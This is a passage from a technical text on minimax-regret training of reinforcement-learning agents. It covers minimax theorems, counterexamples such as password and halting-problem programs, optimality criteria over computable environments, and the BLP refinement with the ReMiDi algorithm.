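| Regret as the adversary's strategy varies | Quasi-concave, upper semicontinuous | Concavelike | It is linear, and the common bound makes it continuous |

Linear functions satisfy all four conditions on shape. Lower semicontinuity means that a policy's regret is no higher than the limit of the regrets of policies that converge to it. Compactness is not enough without continuity. Sion describes a game in which both players pick a number between 0 and 1, and a jump in the wrong place in the payoff leaves a gap of 1. The Kneser–Fan theorem suits the regret game better because it requires no continuity on the adversary's side, so there is no need to define what it means for two programs to be close.

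If all episodes end within the same number of steps, a simpler theorem is enough. Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, state a result that Wald published in 1945 for games in which one player has finitely many options and the other has any number. Here the agent is the player with finitely many options. With two actions, two observations and three decisions, for example, it has 14 possible observation histories and so 2^14 = 16,384 deterministic policies, however many programs there are.

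The agent has an optimal policy because worst-case regret is also lower semicontinuous, and such a function attains its minimum on a compact set. The adversary's set of distributions over infinitely many programs is not compact, and *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) states that compactness on one side guarantees an optimum only for that side. For example, suppose the programs are T-mazes with a prize of 1 − 1/n in the left or right arm and nothing in the other. The agent's best policy is a coin flip, and the value of the game is 1/2. If the adversary hides the prize in either arm with equal probability, it forces a regret of 0.495 when n = 100 and 0.4995 when n = 1,000. A larger n always forces slightly more regret, so the game has no exact equilibrium. It does have a δ-approximate equilibrium for every positive δ, and a training run could reach only an approximate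 equilibrium anyway.

A lemma by Frenk and colleagues also implies that, for any tolerance, some finite list of programs has a minimax regret value within that tolerance of the value for the full set. But a policy trained only on such a list can still have high regret on programs outside it. Suppose the set consists of two T-mazes with a hidden prize of 1 and a third maze that the agent recognises at once and can solve for a return of 5. The minimax regret value is 1/2 with or without the third maze, because solving it does not affect the agent's regret in the other two. But a policy trained only on the T-mazes may fail in the third maze and have a regret of 5 there.

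### What breaks the derivation

**Infinite action sets.** In the first example, the agent's actions are the integers, which form a non-compact set. A language model that answers in text of unlimited length can write any integer, so the same problem arises if a whole answer counts as one action. Limiting the length of answers removes the problem. Infinitely many possible observations are less of a problem because, on any one program, finitely many histories account for nearly all the probability over a fixed number of steps, which is enough for continuity.

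If episodes can run forever without discounting, two actions are enough to rebuild the integer game. The agent can press a button or stop, and program n gives a reward of 1 when the agent stops if it has pressed at least n times. The gap is again 1. As m grows, the policies that stop after m presses converge to one that presses forever. On program n, these policies earn 1 and have zero regret once m reaches n, but the limit policy never stops, so it earns 0 and has regret 1. Regret is therefore not lower semicontinuous.

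Discounting fixes this. Suppose that stopping after m presses now pays 0.9^m, provided, as before, that m is at least n. The agent's best strategy is to draw m uniformly from 1 to 10. This gives a regret of 0.9^11, about 0.31, on each of the first eleven programs and less on the others. The adversary can force the same regret on any policy by mixing those eleven programs suitably, so the value of the game is about 0.31. Discounting works here because it reduces the reward available on programs that take many presses. Even the best policy earns only about 0.005 on program 50.

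Time limits can give the game a solution, but not a useful one, because every policy is then optimal. Suppose there is again no discount, and program n ends without payment once the agent has pressed more than 2n times. Each program's return now depends on finitely many actions, so the derivation applies and the gap closes, but at a value of 1. Whatever the agent's strategy, its number of presses is very unlikely to fall between n and 2n when n is large, so its worst-case regret is 1. The adversary can guarantee a regret of at least 1 − 1/N by choosing at random among N programs whose winning ranges do not overlap, such as 1–2, 3–6 and 7–14. The min-max value was already 1 without the time limits, which only raised the max-min value to match it.

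Worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy when rewards have no common bound. For example, if the hidden prize in T-maze n is worth n, every policy has a regret of at least n/2 on one of the maze's two versions, and n can be arbitrarily large. The Kneser–Fan equality still holds, with infinity on both sides. Regret can even be undefined on a single program. If a program gives a reward of 2^m after m presses, it has no best return to measure regret against. A discount factor of 0.9 does not help, because the discounted reward, 1.8^m, still grows without limit.

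**Policies limited to one neural network.** A network of fixed size cannot in general reproduce every mixture of two other networks, so the agent's set of policies is no longer convex. In the robot example with three grids, an agent that must commit to one of its two policies has a min-max regret of 0.2, which is 0.05 more than the 0.15 the adversary can guarantee with its best mixture of grids. Keeping several networks and drawing one at the start of each episode makes the missing mixtures available again. There may also be no optimal network, because a softmax output gives every action some positive probability and so can approach a deterministic policy but never reach it.

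### Win-or-lose programs

A game with infinitely many actions can still have a value. For games in which each outcome is a win or a loss, Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, identify the pattern responsible when there is no value. Their theorem translates easily to programs that a deterministic policy either solves or fails. The pattern is an infinite triangle, meaning a sequence of policies and a sequence of programs such that policy i solves program j exactly when i is at least j. Without such a triangle, the game has a value, and so does every smaller game obtained by removing policies or programs. Hanneke and colleagues proved this for games with a finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different combinations of wins and losses can occur, and Holzman later showed that this restriction is unnecessary.

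In a game that Hanneke and colleagues call "Guess My Number", the agent wins only if it names the number that the adversary chose. The action set is infinite, as in the integer game, but each answer solves only one program, so no triangle can form. The game has a value, at which the agent's regret is 1. An adversary that chooses uniformly among N numbers forces a regret of at least 1 − 1/N, but no single distribution forces a regret of exactly 1. Programs that give a reward only when the agent enters a hidden password work in much the same way.

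A triangle among the policies suggests that the whole game may have a gap but does not prove it, because some other policy may solve every program in the sequence. Holzman turns this into a sufficient condition for games with countably many options on each side. Suppose that for every endless sequence of policies in which each solves everything the previous one solves and more, some policy solves everything that any of them solves. Then the game has a value and the agent has an optimal strategy. The exact condition also covers weakened versions of the policies, which solve only some of the same programs. The integer game would meet the condition only if the agent could name infinity.

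### Worst-case distributions in reinforcement learning

Kleine Buening and colleagues study the same game from the point of view of an agent that must choose a prior, meaning a distribution over possible environments. They let nature choose the worst prior. They prove that the game has a value when there are finitely many environments with finite states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed episode length. In 2023 they left open whether this extends to uncountable families of priors, such as products of Dirichlet distributions, a standard choice for unknown transition probabilities.

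In this setting the agent has finitely many deterministic policies, so by Wald's theorem the game has a value for any set of environments if nature can mix them freely. The theorem does not apply if nature must choose a single Dirichlet prior, because a mixture of two Dirichlet priors is generally not a Dirichlet prior.

Their results also show that a policy that does as well as possible against the worst distribution need not be an MMR policy, so training an agent against that distribution may not produce one. In the robot example, heading straight does as well as any policy against the adversary's optimal mixture, but it has a regret of 0.6 in the corridor. The MMR policy is a particular mixture of the two policies that are optimal against the adversary's choice, and it has the same average score against that choice as any other mixture of the two.

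The result also depends on the benchmark for regret. Suppose regret is the shortfall from the best policy for the distribution, rather than for each level. An agent that knows the distribution can then always have regret 0, so the max-min value is 0. In the T-mazes with rewards of +1 and −1, the min-max value is still 1, because the adversary can put all its weight on one maze after seeing the policy. The two values therefore differ by 1 in this game, although they are equal under the per-level benchmark.

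The known guarantees for algorithms are much weaker than the existence results. Kleine Buening and colleagues alternate gradient steps for the policy and the prior. They show that, with finitely many environments and a separate set of action probabilities for each history, this reaches a point where further steps bring little improvement, though not necessarily the global optimum. They have no guarantee for parametric policies with Dirichlet priors, where they note that the game may not have a value, but they tested this case with five states, two actions and episodes of 1,000 steps. The jointly trained policy was more robust across six test priors than policies optimised for the uniform prior or for the worst prior found. This is encouraging, but testing six priors does not establish how the policy performs in the worst case.

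### Reachable rewards and the halting problem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every computer program M, whether M eventually stops. So no algorithm can decide, for every environment, whether any positive reward is reachable. For any M, there is an environment whose step function executes one more instruction of M. It gives a reward of 0 while M is running, then gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode when M stops. The agent's actions have no effect. A positive reward is therefore reachable exactly if M stops, so an algorithm that could decide whether one is reachable would also solve the halting problem.

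The best return in this environment is positive if and only if M stops, so no algorithm can compute best returns exactly. With discounting, an algorithm can still approximate them. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives after 5,000 steps is worth about 10^−22, so simulating enough steps gives the best return to any desired accuracy. This only works if each step finishes. If the reset function runs M to the end before the agent sees anything, the first reward may be available immediately or never, and discounting no longer makes the best return possible to approximate.

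Regret is 0 in that environment because the agent has no influence. The choice matters if the agent can either take a reward of 1/2 at the first step and leave, or wait and receive an undiscounted reward of 1 if M ever stops. The agent may read M's code first, and the best policy is to wait if and only if M stops. This policy exists mathematically and has regret 0 for every M, but no algorithm can carry it out.

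Every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4. Suppose an algorithm waits with probability w, which may depend on M. Its regret is (1 − w)/2 if M stops and w/2 if M doesn't. If its regret were below 1/4 for every M, then w would be above 1/2 exactly when M stops, and computing w accurately enough would solve the halting problem. An agent can achieve 1/4 by ignoring the code and flipping a coin, so reading the code doesn't help in the worst case.

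If the adversary has to commit to a distribution first, the agent can get its expected regret close to 0, because a finite number of programs M account for nearly all of the distribution and an algorithm can store the right answer for each of them in a table. Restricting the agent to algorithms therefore creates a minimax gap of 1/4 in a game with two actions and returns between 0 and 1. As the tables get longer, they converge to the policy that no algorithm can carry out, so the set of computable policies is not compact.

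A limit on running time removes this obstacle. If an episode may use at most T instructions in total, an algorithm can find the best return by trying every sequence of actions. The question is then decidable, but the search is far from practical, since two actions and 100 decisions give about 10^30 sequences. A fixed limit also makes the set of programs effectively finite. If each instruction reads at most one symbol of the program's text, the program reads at most T symbols, and programs that differ only in later symbols behave identically. The theorems for finite sets of programs therefore still apply when there are infinitely many program texts.

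A running-time limit that grows with the length of the program does not make the value of the game computable. For any program M and each number n, we can write a pair of programs that run M for n instructions. If M has stopped by then, the two programs become T-mazes, one with a reward of 1 on the left and the other with a reward of 1 on the right. Otherwise they give no reward. We can pad the text of each program so that it stays within its limit. An algorithm can compute the best return on each program in this list, but the value of the game over the whole list is 1/2 if M stops and 0 if it doesn't. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, so none can compute the value for every such list. An algorithm can solve the game for longer and longer finite parts of a list, whose values rise towards the full value, but it cannot in general determine at any stage how much further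 they will rise.

A fixed limit also excludes slow tasks from the guarantee. Suppose M stops at instruction T + 1 and an episode that reaches the limit ends without further reward. Under the limit T, the agent in the waiting game has a regret of 0 if it takes 1/2 and leaves. If the limit rises by one instruction, the same choice has a regret of 1/2, the largest possible in that game.

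## Programs that make the guarantee empty

A regret game can have a value and an optimal policy and still promise nothing about performance. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1. Write M(θ) for the best return that any policy can earn on level θ, and v for the minimax regret value. An ε-MMR policy has a regret of at most v + ε on every level, so

return on θ ≥ M(θ) − v − ε.

If v is 0.1, the agent earns at least 0.9 − ε on any level where the best return is 1. If v is 1, the right-hand side is never above zero, so even a policy that does nothing satisfies the inequality. Every policy is then an MMR policy, because regret cannot exceed 1 and no policy has a worst case below 1. How useful the guarantee is for a set of programs therefore depends on how high those programs can raise v.

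### Programs that nobody can influence

A program that always gives 0 reward is easy to write, on purpose or through a bug. Like the maze with a walled-in goal, it adds no regret and leaves v unchanged, but it makes all policies tie under maximin return. The set of all programs includes this one, so maximin over that set cannot rank policies.

Regret has this property only if the adversary computes it exactly. Suppose a program ignores the agent's actions and gives a reward of 1 or 0 on a coin flip. Every policy averages 0.5, so the true regret is 0. PAIRED, however, estimates regret as the antagonist's best attempt minus the main agent's average. With four attempts, the best is 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375 on average, so the estimate is about 0.44. An adversary trained to maximize this estimate can therefore score well by writing programs with random rewards.

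### Passwords

A password program accepts n binary symbols and gives a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if they match a string in its code. The agent's observations don't depend on that string. There are 2^n such programs for each n. A policy's probabilities of entering the strings add up to 1, so it enters at least one of them with probability 2^(−n) or less. Its regret on the corresponding program is at least 1 − 2^(−n), because the best policy for that program enters the right string.

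This regret is 0.999 for a password of 10 symbols and 0.999999 for one of 20. If the set contains every password of every length and there is no discounting, every policy has a worst-case regret of 1. The game's value is therefore 1 and every policy is optimal, as in "Guess My Number".

Making the set finite hardly helps. If passwords have at most 20 symbols, v is 1 − 2^(−20). An exact MMR policy must then enter every 20-symbol string with equal probability, but in an ordinary maze with a best return of 1 it only has to earn about a millionth. If the tolerance ε is a millionth or more, every policy qualifies. Password programs take only a few lines of code, so a limit on program length would have to be very tight to exclude them. They also need not look like locks. An escape room written by a language model is a password program if the model leaves out the clue.

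PAIRED cannot distinguish a password-locked level that neither agent has solved from an unsolvable one, and neither can a regret estimate based on the agent's highest return so far. This prevents an endless supply of password-locked levels in training. But it also makes the adversary's shortfall η almost 1, so the version of the guarantee for imperfect adversaries is empty too.

### Passwords with discounting

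Discounting weakens password programs because a long password delays the reward. Suppose the agent enters its symbols at steps 0 to n − 1, and the program then pays 1 at every step from step n onward. One wrong symbol ends all reward. Multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ puts returns between 0 and 1, and the best return is then γ^n. Every policy has a regret of at least

γ^n × (1 − 2^(−n))

on one of the n-symbol programs. With γ = 0.99, this is 0.495 for one symbol, rises to 0.99^6 × 63/64 ≈ 0.927 for six and falls to 0.605 for fifty. An agent that picks every symbol by flipping a coin has exactly this regret on each program, so its worst case is 0.927. That makes v equal to 0.927 for the whole family, and adding other programs to the set can only raise it.

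The guarantee now requires an MMR policy to earn at least 0.073 on a level where the best return is 1. But if the reward in a task starts at step 8 or later, the best return is at most 0.99^8 ≈ 0.923, and the guarantee allows the policy to earn nothing. This includes most mazes, since they take more than eight moves.

The guarantee is even weaker for agents with more actions or longer horizons. With 100 actions, a single hidden symbol forces a regret of 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.980. With two actions and γ = 0.999, the worst password has nine symbols and forces a regret of 0.989.

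### Rewards without a limit

Without a limit on rewards, worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy, so all policies tie again. A designer can put rewards on a common scale in more than one way, and the choice matters.

One way is to cap the reward at 1 per step and normalise by the discount factor, as in the example above. This keeps v at 0.927 for the password family, but it neglects tasks with small rewards. If the best return on a program is 0.05, no policy can have a regret above 0.05 there, so a policy can fail the task completely and still meet the guarantee.

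Another way is to rescale each level separately, so that its worst return becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. A program whose returns range from 0.500 to 0.501 then counts as much as one whose returns range from 0 to 1. Rescaling also cancels the effect of discounting. In a 50-symbol password program with γ = 0.99, the best return is 0.605. Rescaling raises this to 1, which makes the regret at least 1 − 2^(−50). If the set includes passwords of every length, v goes back to 1.

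Per-level rescaling also requires the best return on each level, which no algorithm can compute for arbitrary programs. If every policy earns the same return on a level, rescaling divides zero by zero. If returns differ slightly because of rounding errors, rescaling would make that level one of the most important in the set.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which the first action determines all later reward. One action leads to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, and the other to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. The set of all programs also contains the same environment with the two actions swapped. These two programs are like the T-maze pair but with permanent consequences, and every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of them.

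If only one of k actions leads to heaven, the worst-case regret is at least 1 − 1/k, or 0.99 for 100 actions. Discounting doesn't reduce this bound, because rewards in heaven start at the first step.

A longer episode doesn't help either. Suppose an agent has two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 per press and the other nothing. If the agent can switch buttons after a press with no reward, it loses at most 1 over 1,000 steps. If it must keep its first choice and chooses at random, it loses 500 on average.

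Training can hide this problem. The environment resets after each episode, so an agent that keeps returning to the same program can learn which action leads to heaven. In deployment, it may face a new program and have only one chance to choose.

### Programs that predict the agent

In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) construct an environment from the agent's own policy. If the policy is deterministic and computable, a program can run a copy of it at every step and give a reward of 1 for any action except the one the copy chooses. The agent gets 0, while a policy that always chooses a different action from the copy gets 1, so the agent's regret is 1.

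An agent that randomises is harder to exploit. With two actions, an agent that flips a coin at each step gets an average reward of 1/2. But the program can compute the agent's action probabilities and give reward only if the agent takes the less likely action n times in a row, which happens with probability at most 2^(−n). While the code is hidden, such programs add nothing new, because the sequence of unlikely actions is a password and the set already contains every password.

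Lattimore and Hutter point out that their environment is roughly as complex as the policy. For a neural network with a billion parameters stored in two bytes each, the environment's program would be about two gigabytes. They also argue that the world in general doesn't seem to be adversarial in this way. That argument is less reassuring for minimax regret, where an adversary picks the level based on the policy.

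### What remains of the finite theorems

For agents that cannot see the level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the shortfall in deployment is at most ε + g, where g is v minus the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. Ordinary mazes that the agent can recognise and solve have zero irreducible regret, so if v is 1, g is also 1 and the theorem does not rule out total failure on them.

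No other deployment distribution gives a better result. Let A be the average of M(θ) over the deployment levels, and let B be the best average return that a single available policy can achieve on them. The irreducible regret is then A − B, so the theorem guarantees a return of at least

B − ε − g = B − ε − (v − A + B) = A − v − ε.

B cancels out, and since A is at most 1, the guaranteed return is at most zero when v is 1. The password programs have this effect even if the agent never encounters one in deployment. Excluding them all would be difficult, because a program might reveal its password only after some other computation stops, and no general procedure can determine whether that computation will stop.

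The success theorem of Dennis and colleagues does not apply here, because it assumes that one policy succeeds wherever success is possible. The one-symbol passwords 0 and 1 are both solvable, but no policy is certain to solve both. With n symbols, every policy has a success probability of at most 2^(−n) on at least one program. The theorem's conclusion is also false here. When v is 1, a policy that always enters 0 is an MMR policy, although it fails on every password that contains a 1.

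### Letting the agent read the source code

Both theorems give meaningful guarantees again if the policy can see the level. An agent that reads a password program finds the password in the code and enters it. In the heaven-or-hell programs, it reads which action leads to heaven. If every policy is available, the combined policy from the robustness theorem reduces v to 0.

But reading the code is not always enough. A program can store only a hash of the password, as many websites do, and give a reward only if the hash of the agent's entry matches it. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. If the password is a random string of 128 bits, an agent making a trillion guesses per second would need about 10^19 years to try every possible password.

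A policy with zero regret still exists, since a large enough table could list the password for every hash, but no realistic agent could store or compute that table. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' partial-observability theorem covers this case because it holds when the set Φ of available policies is any subset of all policies. Suppose Φ contains only policies that fit on one computer and choose each action within a second. For any single program, Φ includes a policy with the right password written into it, so the best return is 1. But as far as anyone knows, no single policy in Φ can open more than a tiny fraction of the locks, so v is again close to 1. Nobody has proved that hash functions are hard to reverse, although much of computer security relies on this assumption.

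Undecidable programs need no such assumption. In the waiting game, where the agent must guess whether a computation will ever stop, every algorithm has a worst-case regret of at least 1/4. Programs that predict the agent can raise this to 1. By Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can obtain its own text, give it to its copy of the agent, and compute how the agent will act after reading it. If the program rewards only a run of n actions that it predicts are unlikely, any computable agent, randomised or not, gets a reward of at most about 2^(−n). The best policy for that program gets 1, but it differs from the policy the program predicts.

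The table gives the lowest worst-case regret that an agent can achieve on each family of programs, without discounting.

| Program | Code hidden | Code readable, unlimited computing time | Code readable, realistic computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heaven or hell, two actions | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Password of n symbols | 1 − 2^(−n) | 0 | 0 |
| Password of n symbols stored as a hash | 1 − 2^(−n) | 0 | Close to 1 for large n, if the hash is hard to reverse |
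| Take 1/2 now or wait for a computation to stop | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Predicts the agent and pays for n unlikely actions | 1 − 2^(−n) | About 1 − 2^(−n) | About 1 − 2^(−n), if the program can run the agent |

A limit on running time removes the programs in the last two rows if the agent has far more time than the programs do. A program cannot predict an agent whose computation it has no time to run, and the agent has time to search for the best sequence of actions. The limit doesn't remove the hash programs, because a computer can check a hash in well under a millisecond.

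### Optimality over all computable environments

Theorists have asked which standards of good behaviour still distinguish between agents when any computable environment is allowed. Their answers bear on whether another criterion could break the tie among MMR policies.

An obvious tie-breaker is to discard any policy that another policy dominates, meaning that the other does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The policies that remain are called Pareto optimal. In 2002, Marcus Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that an agent maximising its expected return under a prior over environments is Pareto optimal. His later *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls Pareto optimality a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

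Leike and Hutter showed that every policy meets this condition when the set contains all computable environments. Suppose that a rival dominates some policy π. The two must act differently after some history that both can reach. The set contains an environment that replays the observations and rewards of that history. If the agent's next action is the one π would take, it receives a reward of 1 forever, and otherwise it receives 0 forever. π does better than the rival in this environment, so the rival does not dominate it.

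Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". Each one only has to store one finite history and one action, so it is computable even if π is not. It also has finitely many states, so the result holds for much smaller sets. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves the result for any set that contains all computable environments that never stop producing observations. The original theorem required the set to include environments that can end without warning.

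For example, a policy that always enters 0 is the only deterministic policy that opens every lock whose password is all zeros, so no other policy dominates it on the full set. Discounting doesn't change this, so dominance fails to separate policies even where minimax regret with discounting still guarantees something. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that large gains in many environments may be worth small losses in a few. This comparison requires weights on the environments, and Leike and Hutter show that badly chosen weights can favour almost any behaviour.

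Asymptotic optimality requires only that the agent eventually act well. The criterion is based on the difference, at each step, between what the best policy could earn from the agent's current situation and what the agent can expect to earn from there. The strong version requires this difference to shrink to zero, and the weak version requires only that its average over time do so.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments, if the discount function is computable. For example, in an environment where pressing Up gives a reward of 1/2 and pressing Down gives 0, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of Down presses. A second environment behaves identically until then, but afterwards gives a reward of 1 for each Down press that follows a long enough run of them.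 The agent never completes such a run, so it never discovers the difference. It then falls short of the best policy by at least 1/4 forever, on a scale from 0 to 1.

No computable deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, because a program can predict the policy's actions and keep the policy's reward at 0 forever. Lattimore and Hutter construct a non-computable policy that is weakly optimal under the usual geometric discounting because it keeps exploring in ever longer bursts. They also show that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal with the discount weights 1/(k(k+1)), under which an agent plans further ahead as it gets older.

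Randomisation makes a large difference. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe a randomised agent that explores more when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. They prove that it is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable probabilistic environments, provided its horizon is bounded.

Asymptotic optimality therefore rules out some policies, such as always pressing Down, which fails in the first environment above. But it does not penalise an agent for entering a trap, which is a serious defect for anyone who wants a robust agent. Once an agent is in hell, nothing it does can improve its return, so any behaviour counts as optimal. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adds that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore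 every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

**Recoverable environments.** Leike and colleagues also measure the regret that accumulates over the first m steps, compared with the best policy for the environment. In a set of environments with traps, worst-case regret grows in proportion to m. They therefore assume that the environment is recoverable, which means that an agent can follow the worst possible policy for a long time, switch to the best one, and have almost the same prospects as if it had followed the best policy all along. The difference must shrink to zero as the switch comes later.

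If the environment is recoverable, the regret per step of any policy that is asymptotically optimal on average goes to zero. The theorem also requires that the discount weights are positive and never rise, and that the planning horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling, which is asymptotically optimal on average, picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again.

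Geometric discounting meets these requirements but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. Suppose a mistake in a maze takes ten steps to undo, after which the agent can earn 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the delay removes 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, of the remaining value however late the mistake occurs, so the maze is not recoverable. Leike and colleagues mention alternative weights, e^(−√t)/√t, whose horizon keeps growing. With these weights, the same delay removes about 5% of the remaining value at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000.

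Recoverability doesn't restore a worst-case guarantee over the whole set of programs. Suppose each password program lets the agent try again after a wrong entry and pays 1 per step once the lock is open. With the growing horizon, every such program is recoverable. In a million steps, an agent can make 25,000 attempts at a 40-symbol password, which has about 1.1 × 10^12 possibilities. On at least one program, its chance of success is therefore no better than about 1 in 44 million, and its regret per step is still nearly 1. Regret on each program eventually falls as episodes get longer, but for any fixed episode length, a program with a long enough password still has high regret. Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence, and they think finite guarantees are likely impossible in this setting without further assumptions.

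Short passwords with retries are much less of a problem. An agent can try every 10-symbol password in 10 × 1,024 = 10,240 steps, about 1% of a million-step episode, so its worst-case regret on these programs is only about 0.01 per step.

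## Refining minimax regret level by level

When many policies tie on worst-case regret, one option is to keep minimax regret and add a tie-breaker. Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP), which Beukman and colleagues proposed in 2024, breaks ties in rounds. It holds the agent's behaviour fixed on the worst levels, minimises worst-case regret on the remaining levels, and repeats. This works well if the agent can tell from its observations that it is not on one of the worst levels. But the set of all programs contains levels that look alike to the agent, and BLP can fail on them.

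### Regret stagnation

Beukman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a set of many ordinary mazes and the two T-mazes with rewards of +1 and −1. In an ordinary maze, the agent gets a reward of 0.9 if it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent can tell an ordinary maze from a T-maze.

| | T-mazes | Ordinary mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Regret that an MMR policy may have | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Regret of the best available policy | 1.0 | 0 |
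| Regret that further training could remove | 0 | 0.9 |

At equilibrium, the adversary picks each T-maze half the time and never picks an ordinary maze, so the agent gets no more practice on ordinary mazes. The agent flips a coin in the T-mazes, which makes its worst-case regret 1 whether or not it can solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. A single policy could flip a coin in the T-mazes and solve every ordinary maze, but the objective doesn't steer training towards it.

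Game theorists have long known of a similar problem. Farina and Sandholm, in *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, point out that a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee sensible play in parts of a game that players reach only by mistake. In the regret game, the adversary makes a mistake if it chooses an ordinary maze, because a T-maze yields more regret. An abstract of a talk at Microsoft credits Melvin Dresher with proposing a refinement of minimax play in 1961 that takes full advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

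### The refined game

A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions so far in an episode. Given a policy π and a set of levels Θ′, a trajectory is realisable if it can occur when π runs on some level in Θ′. The refined game fixes π's behaviour on all realisable trajectories. The agent may choose any behaviour on other trajectories, and the adversary may choose any level outside Θ′.

A BLP policy comes from solving a sequence of such games. The first is the ordinary regret game. At its equilibrium, Θ′ is the adversary's support, meaning the levels it picks with positive probability. Each later game fixes the agent's behaviour on the levels already in Θ′, then adds the adversary's new equilibrium support to Θ′. The sequence ends when Θ′ contains every level.

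In the maze example, the first round commits the agent to a coin flip in the T-mazes. Its behaviour in ordinary mazes is still unconstrained, because the agent can recognise them. In the next round the adversary can choose only ordinary mazes, so the agent has to solve them, and the worst remaining regret falls from as much as 0.9 to 0.

Beukman and colleagues prove three theorems about this procedure for finite sets of levels. Theorem 4.3 shows that, at equilibrium in a single refined game, the new policy has the same regret as the old one on every level in Θ′, and its largest regret on the other levels is no higher than before. The regret on Θ′ stays the same because the agent's behaviour there cannot change. On the other levels, the agent could keep its old policy, so an equilibrium policy cannot have a higher worst-case regret.

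Theorem 4.4 applies this argument in every round. Every policy in the chain is an MMR policy, and later rounds preserve the regret on all levels in earlier supports. From one policy to the next, the worst-case regret on the remaining levels either stays the same or falls.

Theorem 4.6 shows that a BLP policy agrees with some perfect Bayesian policy on every trajectory that the BLP policy can reach. A perfect Bayesian policy acts optimally after every trajectory, given some belief about which level it is on, and updates that belief by Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies. For each reachable trajectory, the proof uses the adversary from the first round in which that trajectory occurs as the prior. If the agent could do better after that trajectory, it could also do better in that round's game, so the round would not have been at equilibrium. Behaviour on trajectories that the policy never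 reaches does not affect its return, so the proof replaces it with behaviour that is optimal for some belief.

The belief in Theorem 4.6 comes from the adversary and is unrelated to how often levels occur in deployment. An agent can satisfy the theorem by acting as though an ordinary maze could never occur.

BLP also tightens the guarantee for agents that cannot see the level. Let v_i be the worst-case regret at the end of round i on levels outside the earlier supports. If deployment uses only such levels, the final policy falls short of the best available return by at most v_i minus the irreducible regret of the deployment distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' bound uses the first-round value v instead of v_i. In the example, replacing v with v_i lowers the bound on the shortfall for ordinary mazes from 1 to 0.

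### Two simpler refinements that fail

It might seem simpler to require minimax regret after every trajectory. Beukman and colleagues show why two versions of this idea do not work.

One version takes each trajectory in turn, collects the levels that could have produced it, and requires the whole policy to be an MMR policy for those levels. There may be no policy that meets all these requirements at once. Suppose two levels look the same at the first step but need different first actions, and the agent can tell them apart only at the second step. The trajectories that identify the two levels then require different first actions, but the agent must choose its first action before it knows which level it is on.

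The other version measures regret only from the current trajectory onwards. In the counterexample, the agent sees a signal that indicates which of two levels it is in and is correct 99% of the time, then bets $100 on one of them. Following the signal earns $98 on average, so the regret is $2 on both levels. But under the local rule, once the signal has appeared, the agent treats both levels as possible and disregards how much likelier the signal is on one than the other, so it hedges by betting at random. Doing this after either signal gives it a regret of $100.

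BLP avoids this problem by changing behaviour only on trajectories that never occur on the levels already dealt with.

### The ReMiDi algorithm

Beukman and colleagues turn the definition into an algorithm called ReMiDi, short for Refining Minimax Regret Distributions:

1. Train a policy and an adversary on the full set of levels until they reach equilibrium, then save both.
2. Start a new policy and a new adversary.
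3. In each episode, use the saved policies while the trajectory is realisable on the earlier levels, and the new policy once it is not.
4. Update the new policy and adversary only with trajectories that the earlier rounds could not have produced.
5. When the new pair reaches equilibrium, save it and return to step 2, until the adversaries have between them covered every level.

The tested version makes several approximations. It uses PLR⊥ and starts a new buffer of high-regret levels after a fixed number of updates instead of checking for equilibrium. It uses four buffers in the maze experiments and two in the lever and robot experiments. To find overlaps, it repeats the agent's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. It rejects a new level if all its observations match those from an earlier one. The agent has one neural network throughout, and the algorithm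 updates it using only the parts of an episode that differ from earlier levels. This preserves old behaviour only approximately, because changing a network for one input can affect its output for others.

### Experiments with irreducible regret

The smallest experiment has six levels, each lasting one step, and two actions. The rewards are ±0.1, ±0.7 or ±1, and the correct action differs between levels. When each level had its own observation, ordinary regret-based training brought all regrets to zero. Beukman and colleagues then grouped the levels into three pairs and gave both levels in a pair the same observation. Given the rewards, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 1.0 for one pair and 0.175 for each of the other two. Ordinary training soon reached 1.0 on the worst pair and stopped choosing the other levels, where its regret stayed above the optimum. ReMiDi reached the optimum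 on all three pairs.

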